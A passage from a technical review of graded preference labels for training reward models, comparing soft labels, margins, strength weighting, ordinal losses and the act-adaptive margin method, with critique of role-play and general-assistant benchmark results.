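$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The probability on the right is the share of the whole population that prefers $y_1$. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, each reward model has the same expected loss under all labelling systems that satisfy the assumption. With unlimited data, training on any of them would give the same result.

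The theorem concerns limited data and uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit noise. Each of $n$ training pairs gets a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, plus or minus one, and the complexity is the largest signed average of losses that any model $h$ in the family can achieve, averaged over the random draws:

$$\text{Rad} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,\ell(Z_i, h_i)\Big]$$

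Here $\ell(Z_i, h_i)$ is the loss on pair $i$. Standard bounds on the difference between training error and test error get tighter as this number falls. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Rad}_{\text{exact share}} \le \text{Rad}_{\text{graded}} \le \text{Rad}_{\text{binary}}$$

The proof uses the fact that a biased coin toss can turn a graded label into a binary one. A label of 0.75, for example, becomes a win for $y_1$ with probability 0.75 and a loss otherwise. The binary label is therefore the graded label plus coin-toss noise, and a model can fit that noise only if it trains on the binary labels. The inequality doesn't guarantee a gain from graded labels or predict its size.

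The assumption is mild for binary votes. If developers draw annotators at random from the people they care about, the average vote equals the population share. For grades, the numbers attached to the words must also be right, and people who report their own preferences will often break that condition:

| What annotators say | Share preferring A | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds A slightly better | 100% | 0.75 |
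| 62% find A slightly better, 38% find B slightly better | 62% | 0.56 |
| 60% find A slightly better, 40% find B much better | 60% | 0.47 |

These averages use 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". The top row is the pair with the clumsy word. The soft label makes the preference look less widely shared than it is, but the order is right.

The learned gap for Radek's pair, in the middle row, falls from 0.49 to 0.24. Replacing a hard label with 0.75 has the same effect on the expected loss as flipping a quarter of the labels at random, but without the extra variance. The direction of the annotators' labels already reflects their disagreement, so softening each label counts it a second time.

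In the bottom row, the order reverses. A strength-weighted loss favours B even more, because weights of 1 and 3 give A 60 points and B 120. That may suit a developer who wants to maximise total satisfaction, but it is wrong if the reward score is meant to predict which reply most people would choose.

Radek's pair would meet the assumption with these grades if, for instance, annotators called the confession slightly better 48 per cent of the time and declared a tie the other 52 per cent, with nobody favouring the brush-off. People would answer like that only if they were describing the group's opinion rather than their own. Liu and colleagues in effect ask for this when they recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer the reply. Padmakumar and colleagues asked their annotators a similar question about ten imagined people.

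The revised guideline gives the grade a definite meaning, but the method still depends on annotators not sharing a bias when they guess popular taste. Liu and colleagues call their assumption the wisdom of the crowd and cite Francis Galton's 1907 article on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The average was accurate because the errors in the guesses cancelled out. If most annotators overestimate how many readers want guarded characters to open up, adding more annotators won't correct the bias.

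### A test in which the assumption holds

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem on general assistant data, using a strong reward model to stand in for the population. They took its probability for each pair as the exact share and generated labels with five levels, three levels (better, same, worse) or two, always so that the average was correct. They then trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label. These are the mean accuracies on RewardBench, which is outside the training distribution:

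| Label | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |

The gains of 3 to 5 points over binary labels are large relative to the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 1 point or less). Most of the gain came from adding a "same" label. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, scores ranged from 93.3 to 94.0 per cent across all the label types, and the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

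The experiment shows that grades help when they are correct on average, but all the grades came from a model rather than from people. That model had been trained on the same dataset and was top of the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Finer labels pass on more of its judgment, so part of the gain on RewardBench may come from copying a model that already did well there.

A further experiment varied the number of ties among a fixed total of 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties left Llama's RewardBench accuracy unchanged at about 77 per cent and raised Gemma's from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent. The ties had a much larger effect on the gaps between scores. The cross-entropy between the models' predictions and the labelling model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma, because the models trained without ties were far too confident.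 The ties corrected the scale of the scores more than their order, and accuracy depends on the order.

### Ratings and preferences on the same replies

Wang and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison with human grades. Their annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two replies on three levels of strength in either direction, with no option for a tie. The same prompts and replies could therefore train a regression model, which predicts the rating of a single reply, and several kinds of Bradley–Terry model. All of them started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompts were general requests to an assistant, and so was most of the test:

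| Training signal | RewardBench, from the base model | RewardBench, from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Hard preference labels | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Preferences with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength-weighted preferences | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little, provided the training uses all the information in the annotation. The two formats scored similarly, at 93.0 and 92.7. The evidence that preference strength helps is a gain of 1.2 points when training from scratch and 1.0 when starting from the ratings model. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each score has a sampling error of at least half a point, and the researchers picked the best of several checkpoints by its RewardBench score. The gain is small but probably real, because it appears with both starting points.

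Fixed margins didn't improve reward models trained from scratch, which Wang and colleagues explain by comparing losses. If the model scores a "much better" reply 1 point above the other, it has ranked them correctly, but the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If it scores that reply 3 points below, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15. Weighting therefore penalises serious mistakes more than a margin does, and penalises correct rankings with a small score gap less. The researchers add that weighting should reduce the effect of annotation errors, because people make more of them when the preference is slight, but they don't test this.

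Asking annotators for both ratings and preferences worked better than deriving preferences from the ratings. A reward model trained on the ratings scored 93.0. Further training on directly collected preferences raised its score to 93.7, while further training on preferences derived from rating differences gave 92.9. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases, so the five-point scale was evidently too coarse to register the difference.

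These grades were cleaner than most developers could expect. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. They then dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where those three still differed widely, and the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero. The best weighted model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 without the filter for wide disagreement, and to 92.3 with every annotation included, though even those labels would be less noisy than one annotator's grade on a role-play pair.

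### Do learned thresholds help?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares ordinal regression with the other graded losses on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, again mostly general assistant data. It trains three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset. The averages over the six combinations are:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Fixed margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
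| Strength-weighted | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression has the best average and wins 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. But the paper uses a single random seed, and the same loss with separate thresholds does no better than a fixed margin. The symmetric and separate-threshold versions differ by only three extra threshold parameters, so a gap of over 3 points between them suggests that the results are sensitive to tuning or chance. The symmetric version's lead of under 2 points over the strength-weighted loss is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

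The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on plain hard labels, so it can't show whether grades help at all. A separate analysis includes one, but only for one base model and one dataset. The hard-label model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.8, while the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, with an average gap of 0.5. Smaller mistakes would do less damage in reinforcement learning, but a model that shrank all its gaps would also shrink its mistaken ones, so interpreting this difference requires the gaps on correctly ranked pairs too. Overfitting may also have contributed. The paper trains for eight epochs, and Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models overfit this preference data after one, although the paper uses the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

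In one experiment, the researchers moved every label one level up or down at random, so that "slightly better" became either a tie or "better". The RewardBench average went from 84.3 to 84.6. The direction of the labels seems to have been enough, since the corruption never reversed a preference, and the exact grade probably contributed little to accuracy. The researchers conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic errors, but these errors were random, so shifting the thresholds could not undo them.

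The ordinal model predicts preference strength, but not very well. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it chose the exact level out of seven 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. Always answering "no difference" would score about 22 and 55 per cent, based on the label distribution that Wang and colleagues report. Fitting thresholds to the other models after training did worse than this baseline, scoring at most 16.1 and 49 per cent.

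### Margins from simulated votes

Padmakumar and colleagues came closest to subjective dialogue, with a test on prompts that have several valid answers. They wanted the reward gap to reflect how many people would agree, but their training data had only one human label per pair. So they asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge each pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin:

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

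With $n = 10$ votes, of which $k$ favour one particular reply, the margin is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous verdict. They added it to the loss of a small reward model and compared the model's predictions with human estimates of popular preference:

| Test prompts | Number | Correlation without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Several valid answers, unfamiliar datasets | 34 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
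| One valid answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The improvement appears where the theory predicts it, but the samples are small. A correlation of 0.57 on 106 items has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.43 to 0.69, and the new figure falls well inside it. Three annotators supplied all the human estimates. None of the six datasets was a role-play collection, so the comparison tests subjective prompts rather than sustained dialogue in character.

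The method also has two weaknesses that a soft label would avoid. An evenly split pair gets a margin of 0, but the ordinary hard-label loss that remains still pushes the two scores apart. And because the formula uses an absolute value, ten votes for the reply that the human rejected produce a margin of 1, so the loss enforces the human's label most strongly even when the simulated voters unanimously contradict it. Ten samples from one language model also may not resemble ten readers, since the samples vary with the model's uncertainty rather than with differences in taste.

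### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

DPO can use grades too, with the implied reward gap $h$ in place of $d$. Wang and colleagues trained DPO models with hard labels, margins and strength weights. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult assistant requests, the three scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. These differences are too small to show whether the strength labels helped.

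The standard soft-label version of DPO applies the cross-entropy above to $h$, so it stops when the model's implied probability matches the label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this is the wrong goal for a model that has to write good replies. It proposes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2s-1)\,h\big)$$

With $s = 1$, the geometric loss is ordinary DPO. With $s = 0.5$, it is constant, so the pair has no effect, whereas cross-entropy would push the gap between the two replies toward zero. At $s = 0.75$ and a gap of 2, cross-entropy narrows the gap with a strength of 0.13, and the geometric loss widens it with the same strength. Using the geometric loss therefore behaves like weighting each pair by the strength of its preference, with zero weight for ties.

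The paper illustrates its argument with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which the training data has a peak in a low-reward region. The cross-entropy version fits the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favours the low-reward peak because the data contains so many examples there. Ordinary DPO and the geometric version exaggerate the reward differences enough to overcome this effect. The example shows that modelling preferences accurately does not guarantee good replies. But a developer could also keep the accurate rewards and lower the penalty for moving away from the data, which would concentrate the policy on high-reward actions.

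In the paper's main experiments, a language model supplied the soft labels for summaries, assistant replies and plans. The paper reports that the geometric loss did best overall and that its advantage was clearest when most labels were only moderately confident. Most role-play labels would probably be only moderately confident too, but the experiments included neither role-play nor human vote shares.

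Kim and colleagues go the other way and make the model more cautious about split votes. Instead of trusting the soft label $s$, they train against the least favourable value within

$$s \pm \sqrt{\rho\, s(1-s)}$$

where $\rho$ sets how much the label might be off. With $\rho = 0.1$, Radek's 0.62 becomes 0.47 if the model currently favours the confession and 0.77 if it favours the brush-off. Either way, the push is towards a gap of zero, so the model treats the pair as a tie. A 95 per cent share still produces a gap of 2.0, down from 2.9. A hard label has $s(1-s) = 0$, so the method leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues report that this resists noisy labels better than existing DPO variants on general instructions and a public-health task.

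For a 62–38 split, the geometric loss therefore keeps slowly widening the gap, while Kim and colleagues' loss closes it. Widening the gap is reasonable if the developer wants only the most popular reply, but closing it is safer if the dialogue model should sometimes let Radek stay guarded.

### When a grade adds noise

People use strength scales differently. One annotator might call any clear improvement "much better", while another saves the phrase for replies that fix a broken scene. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength together using weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after they kept only the three most similar answers for each comparison, but this filtering raises agreement whether or not the answers are right.

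Each loss depends on the scale differently. Fixed soft labels need a correct probability for each grade, and margins need a correct distance in units of reward. Weights only need to rank the grades correctly by reliability. Ordinal regression learns the distances, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* fits one set of thresholds to all annotators' labels. A developer who kept annotators' identities could fit separate thresholds for each person and remove much of the difference in how they use the scale. HelpSteer2-Preference averages grades across annotators, which makes it impossible to fit thresholds for each person.

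People seem to repeat "slightly better" judgments least reliably, though the evidence comes from a small retest. This is a reason to give such labels less influence, as weights and soft labels do. It is also a reason to avoid fine distinctions near the middle of the scale, where a model would mostly be fitting noise.

Ding and colleagues object more broadly that scoring separate dimensions adds noise, but they offer no controlled comparison. HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to providing one, using assistant data. Training on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 and training on all five qualities scored 92.4, a difference that favors their view but is within the margin of error. The result for converted ratings supports them slightly more, since direct comparisons added something that rating differences didn't. But the helpfulness ratings, when used as ratings, were as good a training signal as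 the best preferences. Numerical scores were therefore not too noisy to learn from in that dataset, though annotators may agree more easily on helpfulness than on charm.

Grades are most likely to help role-play when they separate failures from matters of taste. If "much better" means that the other reply broke the character or the plot, the grade gives the reward model evidence for a wide score gap, which a single hard label can't provide. Grades are least likely to help when both replies are good and the grade reflects only how much one annotator liked each.

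Before choosing a loss, developers can check whether the strength of a preference helps predict what other people will prefer. A second annotator compares the replies in a few hundred graded pairs, and the developers calculate how often the two annotators pick the same reply at each grade. If the annotators agree on 90 per cent of the "much better" pairs and 60 per cent of the "slightly better" ones, the grade is informative about other people's preferences. If both figures are near 70 per cent, the grade reflects how the first annotator uses words, and merging the categories loses nothing.

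The same check would work on RoleRM's rankings, which give a rough measure of preference strength without annotators having to state it. If a second annotator agrees that the first-ranked response is better than the fifth much more often than that the first is better than the second, the difference in rank could be used to weight each pair in the loss. Ding and colleagues gave every pair the same weight.

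## Inferring strength and uncertainty inside the reward model

Most preference datasets record only which reply annotators preferred. But the language model underlying a reward model assigns a probability to every reply, and some researchers use this probability to estimate how far apart two replies are. Others have the model predict a probability for each possible rating, which can represent uncertainty that a single score can't. Both approaches produce graded information from binary or coarse labels, but the grades may reflect the model's predictions more than readers' preferences.

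### A margin from the model's own predictions

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model itself to compute a separate margin for each role-play pair. The revised version, which appeared in July 2026 as *Act-Adaptive Margin*, reports very different gains from the original.

The method keeps the part of the language model that predicts the next word, which developers normally remove. For a reply $y$ made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ (words or parts of words), the language-modelling loss is

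$$\ell(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A low loss means that the model finds the reply likely in that context. The act-adaptive margin is the loss on the rejected reply minus the loss on the chosen one:

$$M = \ell(y_l) - \ell(y_w)$$

The margin enters the Bradley–Terry loss in the usual place, and a small fine-tuning term preserves the model's ability to write replies in character:

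$$L = -\log\sigma(d - M) + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss for training a language model to write given replies, and Fang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. They reason that a model that predicts good role-play well also understands it well, so its predictions can show how much confidence a label deserves.

Suppose the model's average loss per token is 2.1 on Radek's brush-off, 2.3 on his confession, and 2.9 on a reply in which he forgets that he works in a pharmacy. Using averages to keep the numbers small, and with a reward gap of 0.5 in both pairs, the margin has these effects:

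| Chosen and rejected replies | Margin | Loss | Push on the gap | Push without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-off over forgotten job | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Confession over brush-off | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The model's scores agree with the first label, so training requires a wider gap between them. The scores mildly contradict the second label, so the margin is negative and training pushes them apart less strongly. The fixed margins in Llama 2 could not weaken training in this way because they were never negative.

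The published formula sums the loss over tokens, whereas training software usually averages it. If all three replies are 40 tokens long, summing gives margins of 32 and −8, which are 40 times the averaged values. Training would then push the first pair apart at almost full strength until the gap neared 32, but would barely push the second pair apart.

Fang and colleagues derive the margin from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They treat the chosen and rejected replies as samples from two distributions and compare the model's predictions with each. They drop two entropy terms because these don't depend on the model's weights. But the terms can differ between pairs, so dropping them matters for an adaptive margin, which is meant to treat pairs differently.

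The margin $M$ depends on weights that change during training. If the gradient passes through $M$, the model can lower its loss by making the rejected reply more probable, which shrinks the margin. Developers can prevent this by treating $M$ as a constant at each step, but *ChARM* doesn't specify whether its training did so. The fine-tuning term should also counteract the effect if it trains on the chosen replies.

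### What the margin does to the scores

With many votes on one pair, training fits $d - M$, rather than $d$, to the log-odds of the vote. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the confession, and $M$ is the brush-off's language-modelling loss minus the confession's, the learned gap is

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + M$$

Reversing the label reverses the signs of both $d$ and $M$, so the same result holds for both groups of voters. If the confession gets 62 per cent of the vote and the margin is −0.2, its lead falls from 0.49 to 0.29, which corresponds to a 57 per cent share. A margin of −0.8 would put the brush-off ahead, even though most people preferred the confession.

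The margin therefore acts as a built-in bonus for replies to which the language model assigns high probability. This could be useful when labels are scarce, because a reward model can't learn much about unseen characters from a few thousand pairs. The language model has been trained on a great deal of dialogue, and a reply to which it assigns very low probability may well contradict the scene. The bonus could therefore raise accuracy even though it carries no information about how strongly people prefer one reply over another.

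### Accuracy on seen and new characters

Fang and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. One judged knowledge consistency, meaning whether a reply fits the character's identity and background. The other judged attractiveness, which covers emotional expression, style and interactivity. They had 4,873 annotated pairs for consistency and 4,600 for attractiveness. The test measured agreement with human labels, separately for characters in the training data and for new ones. These are the 2025 results, in per cent:

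| Reward model | Consistency, seen | Consistency, new | Consistency, average | Attractiveness, seen | Attractiveness, new | Attractiveness, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Margin only | 67.4 | 62.6 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| Margin and fine-tuning term | 73.8 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
| All of these and self-evolution | 74.4 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 | 68.2 |

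The margin and the fine-tuning term together raised average accuracy by 12.1 points for consistency and 11.3 for attractiveness. Every figure for seen or new characters is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each was measured on 500 test pairs and has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The gains are too large to be explained by sampling error.

However, the plain Bradley–Terry baseline did about as well as guessing on new characters, so almost any useful extra information would have improved it. The paper reports one result per setting, without repeated runs, so a poor training run could have contributed to the baseline's weak result.

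The margin and the fine-tuning term seem to help in different ways. On new characters, the margin alone added 11.8 points for consistency and 6.2 for attractiveness, and the fine-tuning term then added only 0.8 and 1.0. On seen characters, the fine-tuning term added 6.4 and 8.8, perhaps because it taught the model how the characters in the training set speak. This explanation may fit the results better than that of Fang and colleagues, who credit the term with preserving the model's general ability to play roles. If that were the main effect, the term should have helped more with new characters.

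The paper calls its baseline the Bradley–Terry model and describes it as lacking self-evolution and the margin, but it is unclear whether the baseline kept the fine-tuning term. The experiment lacks a plain Bradley–Terry result if it did, and a separate test of the fine-tuning term if it didn't.

Ranking the test pairs by language-modelling loss alone would also have helped. If this got around 60 per cent right on new characters, most of the improvement there would probably come from the language model's prior knowledge. If it did no better than chance, the margin must be improving what the reward model learns from the labels.

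### Results on general tasks, and the revised figures

Fang and colleagues also trained general reward models on the 80,000 Skywork pairs that RoleRM later used. They compared the act-adaptive margin with margins that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied directly:

| Training | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| Margins from GPT-4o | 88.2 | 66.2 |
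| Act-adaptive margin | 90.5 | 68.1 |

More than half of the RewardBench gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 88.0 to 94.8 per cent. On ordinary chat it rose only from 88.3 to 88.9. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the margin helped with code but lowered accuracy on mathematics from 85.7 to 75.0. If the method's advantage came from handling ambiguous preferences, chat should have improved more than reasoning. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that a language model often assigns a higher probability to a sound argument than to a flawed one.

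The revised paper makes a more modest claim about role-play:

| | *ChARM*, May 2025 | *Act-Adaptive Margin*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of the margin | One | Two |
| Gain over Bradley–Terry on role-play | 13 points, including self-evolution | 4.85% |
| Gain over Bradley–Terry on general tasks | 3.1 points on RewardBench, 1.3 on JudgeBench | 2.95% |

The 13-point figure is the average of gains of 12.9 points for consistency and 13.1 for attractiveness, although the text of *ChARM* swaps the two numbers. Most of the difference between the versions must come from a change in the baseline, the test or the form of the margin rather than from leaving out self-evolution, since the 2025 gain without it was still more than 11 points. The later figure is safer to quote because the 2025 baseline had learned so little about new characters.

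The versions also describe the annotators differently. *ChARM* says that experts labelled its training pairs, while Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, say they recruited annotators through crowdsourcing. These statements may refer to different stages of the work. The 2025 paper gives no agreement rate for the test labels, so readers cannot tell whether 74 per cent accuracy on seen characters is mediocre or close to the limit set by human disagreement.

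### When self-evolution helps and when it hurts

Fang and colleagues use the first reward model to enlarge its own training set, which they call self-evolution. For each pair in a pool of 20,000 unlabelled samples, the model computes

$$Q = G + M$$

where $G$ is the reward gap and $M$ the act-adaptive margin. Pairs with a high $Q$ go straight into the training set. Pairs with a low $Q$ go in after a rewrite that makes the rejected reply worse. The rest wait for the next round, when a retrained model scores them again.

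The researchers tried this with two sizes of human-labelled seed set. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Round | Consistency, 2,250 seed pairs | Attractiveness, 2,250 seed pairs | Consistency, 4,800 seed pairs | Attractiveness, 4,800 seed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.2 | 57.4 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| 1 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 61.0 |
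| 4 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 58.8 |

With the smaller seed set, average accuracy rose from 58.8 to 62.1 per cent over four rounds, slightly above the 61.3 per cent that 4,800 human-labelled pairs achieved without self-evolution. With the larger set, it peaked at 63.1 per cent in the second round and returned to 61.3 by the fourth. Most of these changes are within sampling error, so the rise and fall may be partly due to chance.

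The headline results also benefit from choosing the best round. The headline accuracies for new characters, 64.4 and 62.6 per cent, match the highest figures for the larger seed set, which come from the first round for consistency and the second for attractiveness. The researchers appear to have chosen each round by its accuracy on the same test they used for the reported results. A separate validation set would have given a fairer estimate of the gain.

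Fang and colleagues suggest that the later rounds overfitted to noisy data. The way they select pairs could make this worse. If $\sigma(d - M)$ is the model's predicted preference probability, as in the training loss, then $G - M$ is its log-odds for a new pair. A pair with $G = 1$ and $M = 1$ therefore has a predicted probability of 0.5, but $Q$ adds the margin instead of subtracting it, so the pair scores 2. This favours pairs where the chosen reply is just the more probable text. Training the next model on those pairs further encourages it to reward probable text.

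The rewrites also shift the data in another way. In one example, Nobita, a boy facing an exam, asks the robot cat Doraemon for bread that lets people memorise whatever they press it against. In the chosen reply, Doraemon reluctantly lends it to him. In the rejected one, Doraemon refuses, tells Nobita off for never studying, and stomps angrily. Many readers might prefer the refusal. One rewrite replaces it with a reply whose speaker claims to be another character, Shizuka. Another keeps the refusal but deletes the stomping.

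The first rewrite replaces a question of taste with a case of role confusion, which is easier to label correctly but provides no evidence about whether people want Doraemon to be strict. The second trains the model to treat stage directions as a sign of quality. The enlarged training set therefore contains more clear failures and surface cues relative to close comparisons.

### Why likelihood isn't strength of preference

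Length is the most obvious problem with using likelihood to measure quality. Suppose a chosen reply has 80 tokens with an average loss of 2.2, and a rejected reply has 40 tokens with an average loss of 2.6. The chosen reply is more predictable per token, but its total loss is 176, compared with 104 for the rejected reply. The summed margin is −72, so training would ignore the label only because the better reply is longer. Averaging the loss over tokens removes most of this effect.

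Even an average favors familiar wording. Radek's brush-off might be a stock phrase that appears in thousands of stories, or an odd gesture that reveals his character. The language model will usually assign the stock phrase a higher probability, while an annotator who values originality may prefer the gesture. When the annotator's label contradicts the language model's probabilities, the act-adaptive margin weakens the label, even though it may reflect a judgment the reward model still needs to learn.

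A language model can also favour text like its own. Three of the six models that wrote candidate replies for Fang and colleagues' dataset belong to the Qwen2.5 family, as does the reward model. In a comparison with a GPT-4o reply, a Qwen reply may get a lower loss because of its phrasing alone.

New characters in the test aren't necessarily new to the language model. Twelve of the dataset's 13 character categories are real people or figures from published works, such as films, novels and games, and the other is custom characters. The model may have been trained on many texts about Hermione Granger before it was given any preference labels, but it can't have been trained on texts about a custom character like Radek. Separate results for custom characters would show whether the margin still helps when the profile is the model's only source of information about the character.

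Researchers could test directly whether the margin measures strength by asking annotators to label a few hundred pairs as "slightly better" or "much better" and comparing those labels with $M$. Higher pairwise accuracy wouldn't show this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

### Margins from ensembles and representations

Developers can also train several reward models on the same pairs and use the average gap between the two replies' scores as a margin. Suppose five models score one reply higher than the other by 1.4, 1.1, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.3. The average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is only 0.2, so a large margin seems justified. On another pair, the gaps are 1.8, −0.9, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.4, but the standard deviation of 1.1 is a reason not to trust it.

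The spread among an ensemble's predictions measures the uncertainty left by the training data, not disagreement among readers. Five models trained on many similar scenes may all predict that readers will split 62–38, with almost no spread. They may also all make the same mistake, since they usually share a base model and a set of labels.

Margins can also come from the distance between two replies in the model's internal representation. Distance alone is a poor measure of preference strength, because replies as different as Radek's two can be close in quality. Distance along a direction that separates known good replies from known bad ones would be a better measure, but finding that direction requires examples whose quality isn't in dispute.

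*APLOT* (2025) combines semantic similarity with the model's predicted reward differences. It measures the distance between chosen and rejected responses using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and uses that distance as the margin. This is meant to focus training on difficult pairs and avoid overfitting on easy ones.

This is close to the opposite of what the act-adaptive margin does. Fang and colleagues require a wider gap where the language model already agrees with the label, and a narrower one where it doesn't. Both policies can make sense, depending on why a pair is difficult. If the rejected reply subtly contradicts the plot, extra training on the pair should help. If readers are divided, extra training exaggerates one side's preference. A model's confidence is low in both cases, so we can't use it to choose between the policies.

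### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. A language model can provide such a distribution through the probabilities it gives to the nine digits. If the ratings of two replies are independent draws from their distributions, the probability that the first reply gets the higher rating is a double sum:

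$$P(\text{first higher}) = \sum_{i=2}^{9}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_1(i)\,p_2(j)$$

Each term is the probability that the first reply gets rating $i$ and the second gets a lower rating $j$. A smaller scale with three ratings shows how this works:

| Reply | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Brush-off | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The confession wins if it gets a 2 and the brush-off gets a 1, or if it gets a 3 and the brush-off gets a 1 or a 2:

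$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.48$$

The brush-off wins with probability 0.17, and the two tie with probability 0.35. Training on a label that favours the confession raises the confession's 0.48 probability of winning by shifting its rating distribution up and the brush-off's down. Because the sum depends on which ratings are higher, the model learns that the digits have an order.

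Preference pairs alone still don't determine what a rating means, because ratings of 9 for the winner and 8 for the loser fit the preference label just as well as 2 and 1. The paper addresses this with region tuning, which uses a small number of extra labels for absolute quality. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good, and training concentrates each reply's probability in the region that matches its label. The winner can't have a lower quality label than the loser, so a pair can have six of the nine possible combinations of labels.

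The simplest way to achieve this is to keep only the terms of the double sum in which both ratings fall in the correct regions. Suppose the winner is good and the loser is bad, and the model puts 70 per cent of the winner's probability in the good region and half of the loser's in the bad region. Every good rating is higher than every bad one, so the restricted sum is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The model may assign a probability close to 1 to the correct order, but the loss is still 1.05 because its estimates of both replies' absolute quality are inaccurate. When both replies are good, the model has to rate the winner above the loser within the range 7 to 9.

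Region tuning suits role-play because it distinguishes a choice between two good replies from a choice between two bad ones, which a hard preference label treats identically. Because the levels are coarse, annotators also don't have to decide whether a charming reply deserves a 7 or an 8. The paper's final method, region flooding tuning, refines the objective to preserve desirable properties of the original model.

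### Two peaks and divided readers

Suppose 62 per cent of readers would give Radek's confession an 8 and the other 38 per cent would give it a 3. Its average would be 6.1, almost the same as that of a bland reply that everyone rates 6, so a single score would hardly distinguish the two. A rating distribution could distinguish them, because the confession's would have two peaks. A developer could then choose the bland reply for a new user and try the confession with someone who enjoys emotional scenes.

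Whether training produces those peaks depends partly on how the loss treats ties. Suppose the model trains on 100 separate votes for Radek's pair, and a tie gets no credit. The best fit gives the confession a 62 per cent chance of the higher rating, the brush-off 38 per cent, and a tie zero. This requires the two replies' ratings to interleave, so at least one reply's distribution must have separate peaks on either side of the other's ratings. The confession could split between 3 and 8 while the brush-off stays at 6, but the brush-off could equally well be the one that splits, so we can't tell from the votes alone which reply divided the readers. If a tie counted as half a win for each reply, two overlapping single-peaked distributions could fit the same votes.

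A group of people who each waver would produce the same votes and could produce the same peaks. Differences in how people use the scale could also produce those peaks. Suppose half the annotators are generous and give the confession an 8 and the brush-off a 7, while the strict half give them 4 and 3. Both distributions have two peaks, although everybody prefers the confession. The double sum would give the confession only a 75 per cent chance of winning, because it treats the ratings as independent and sometimes compares a strict rating of the confession with a generous rating of the brush-off.

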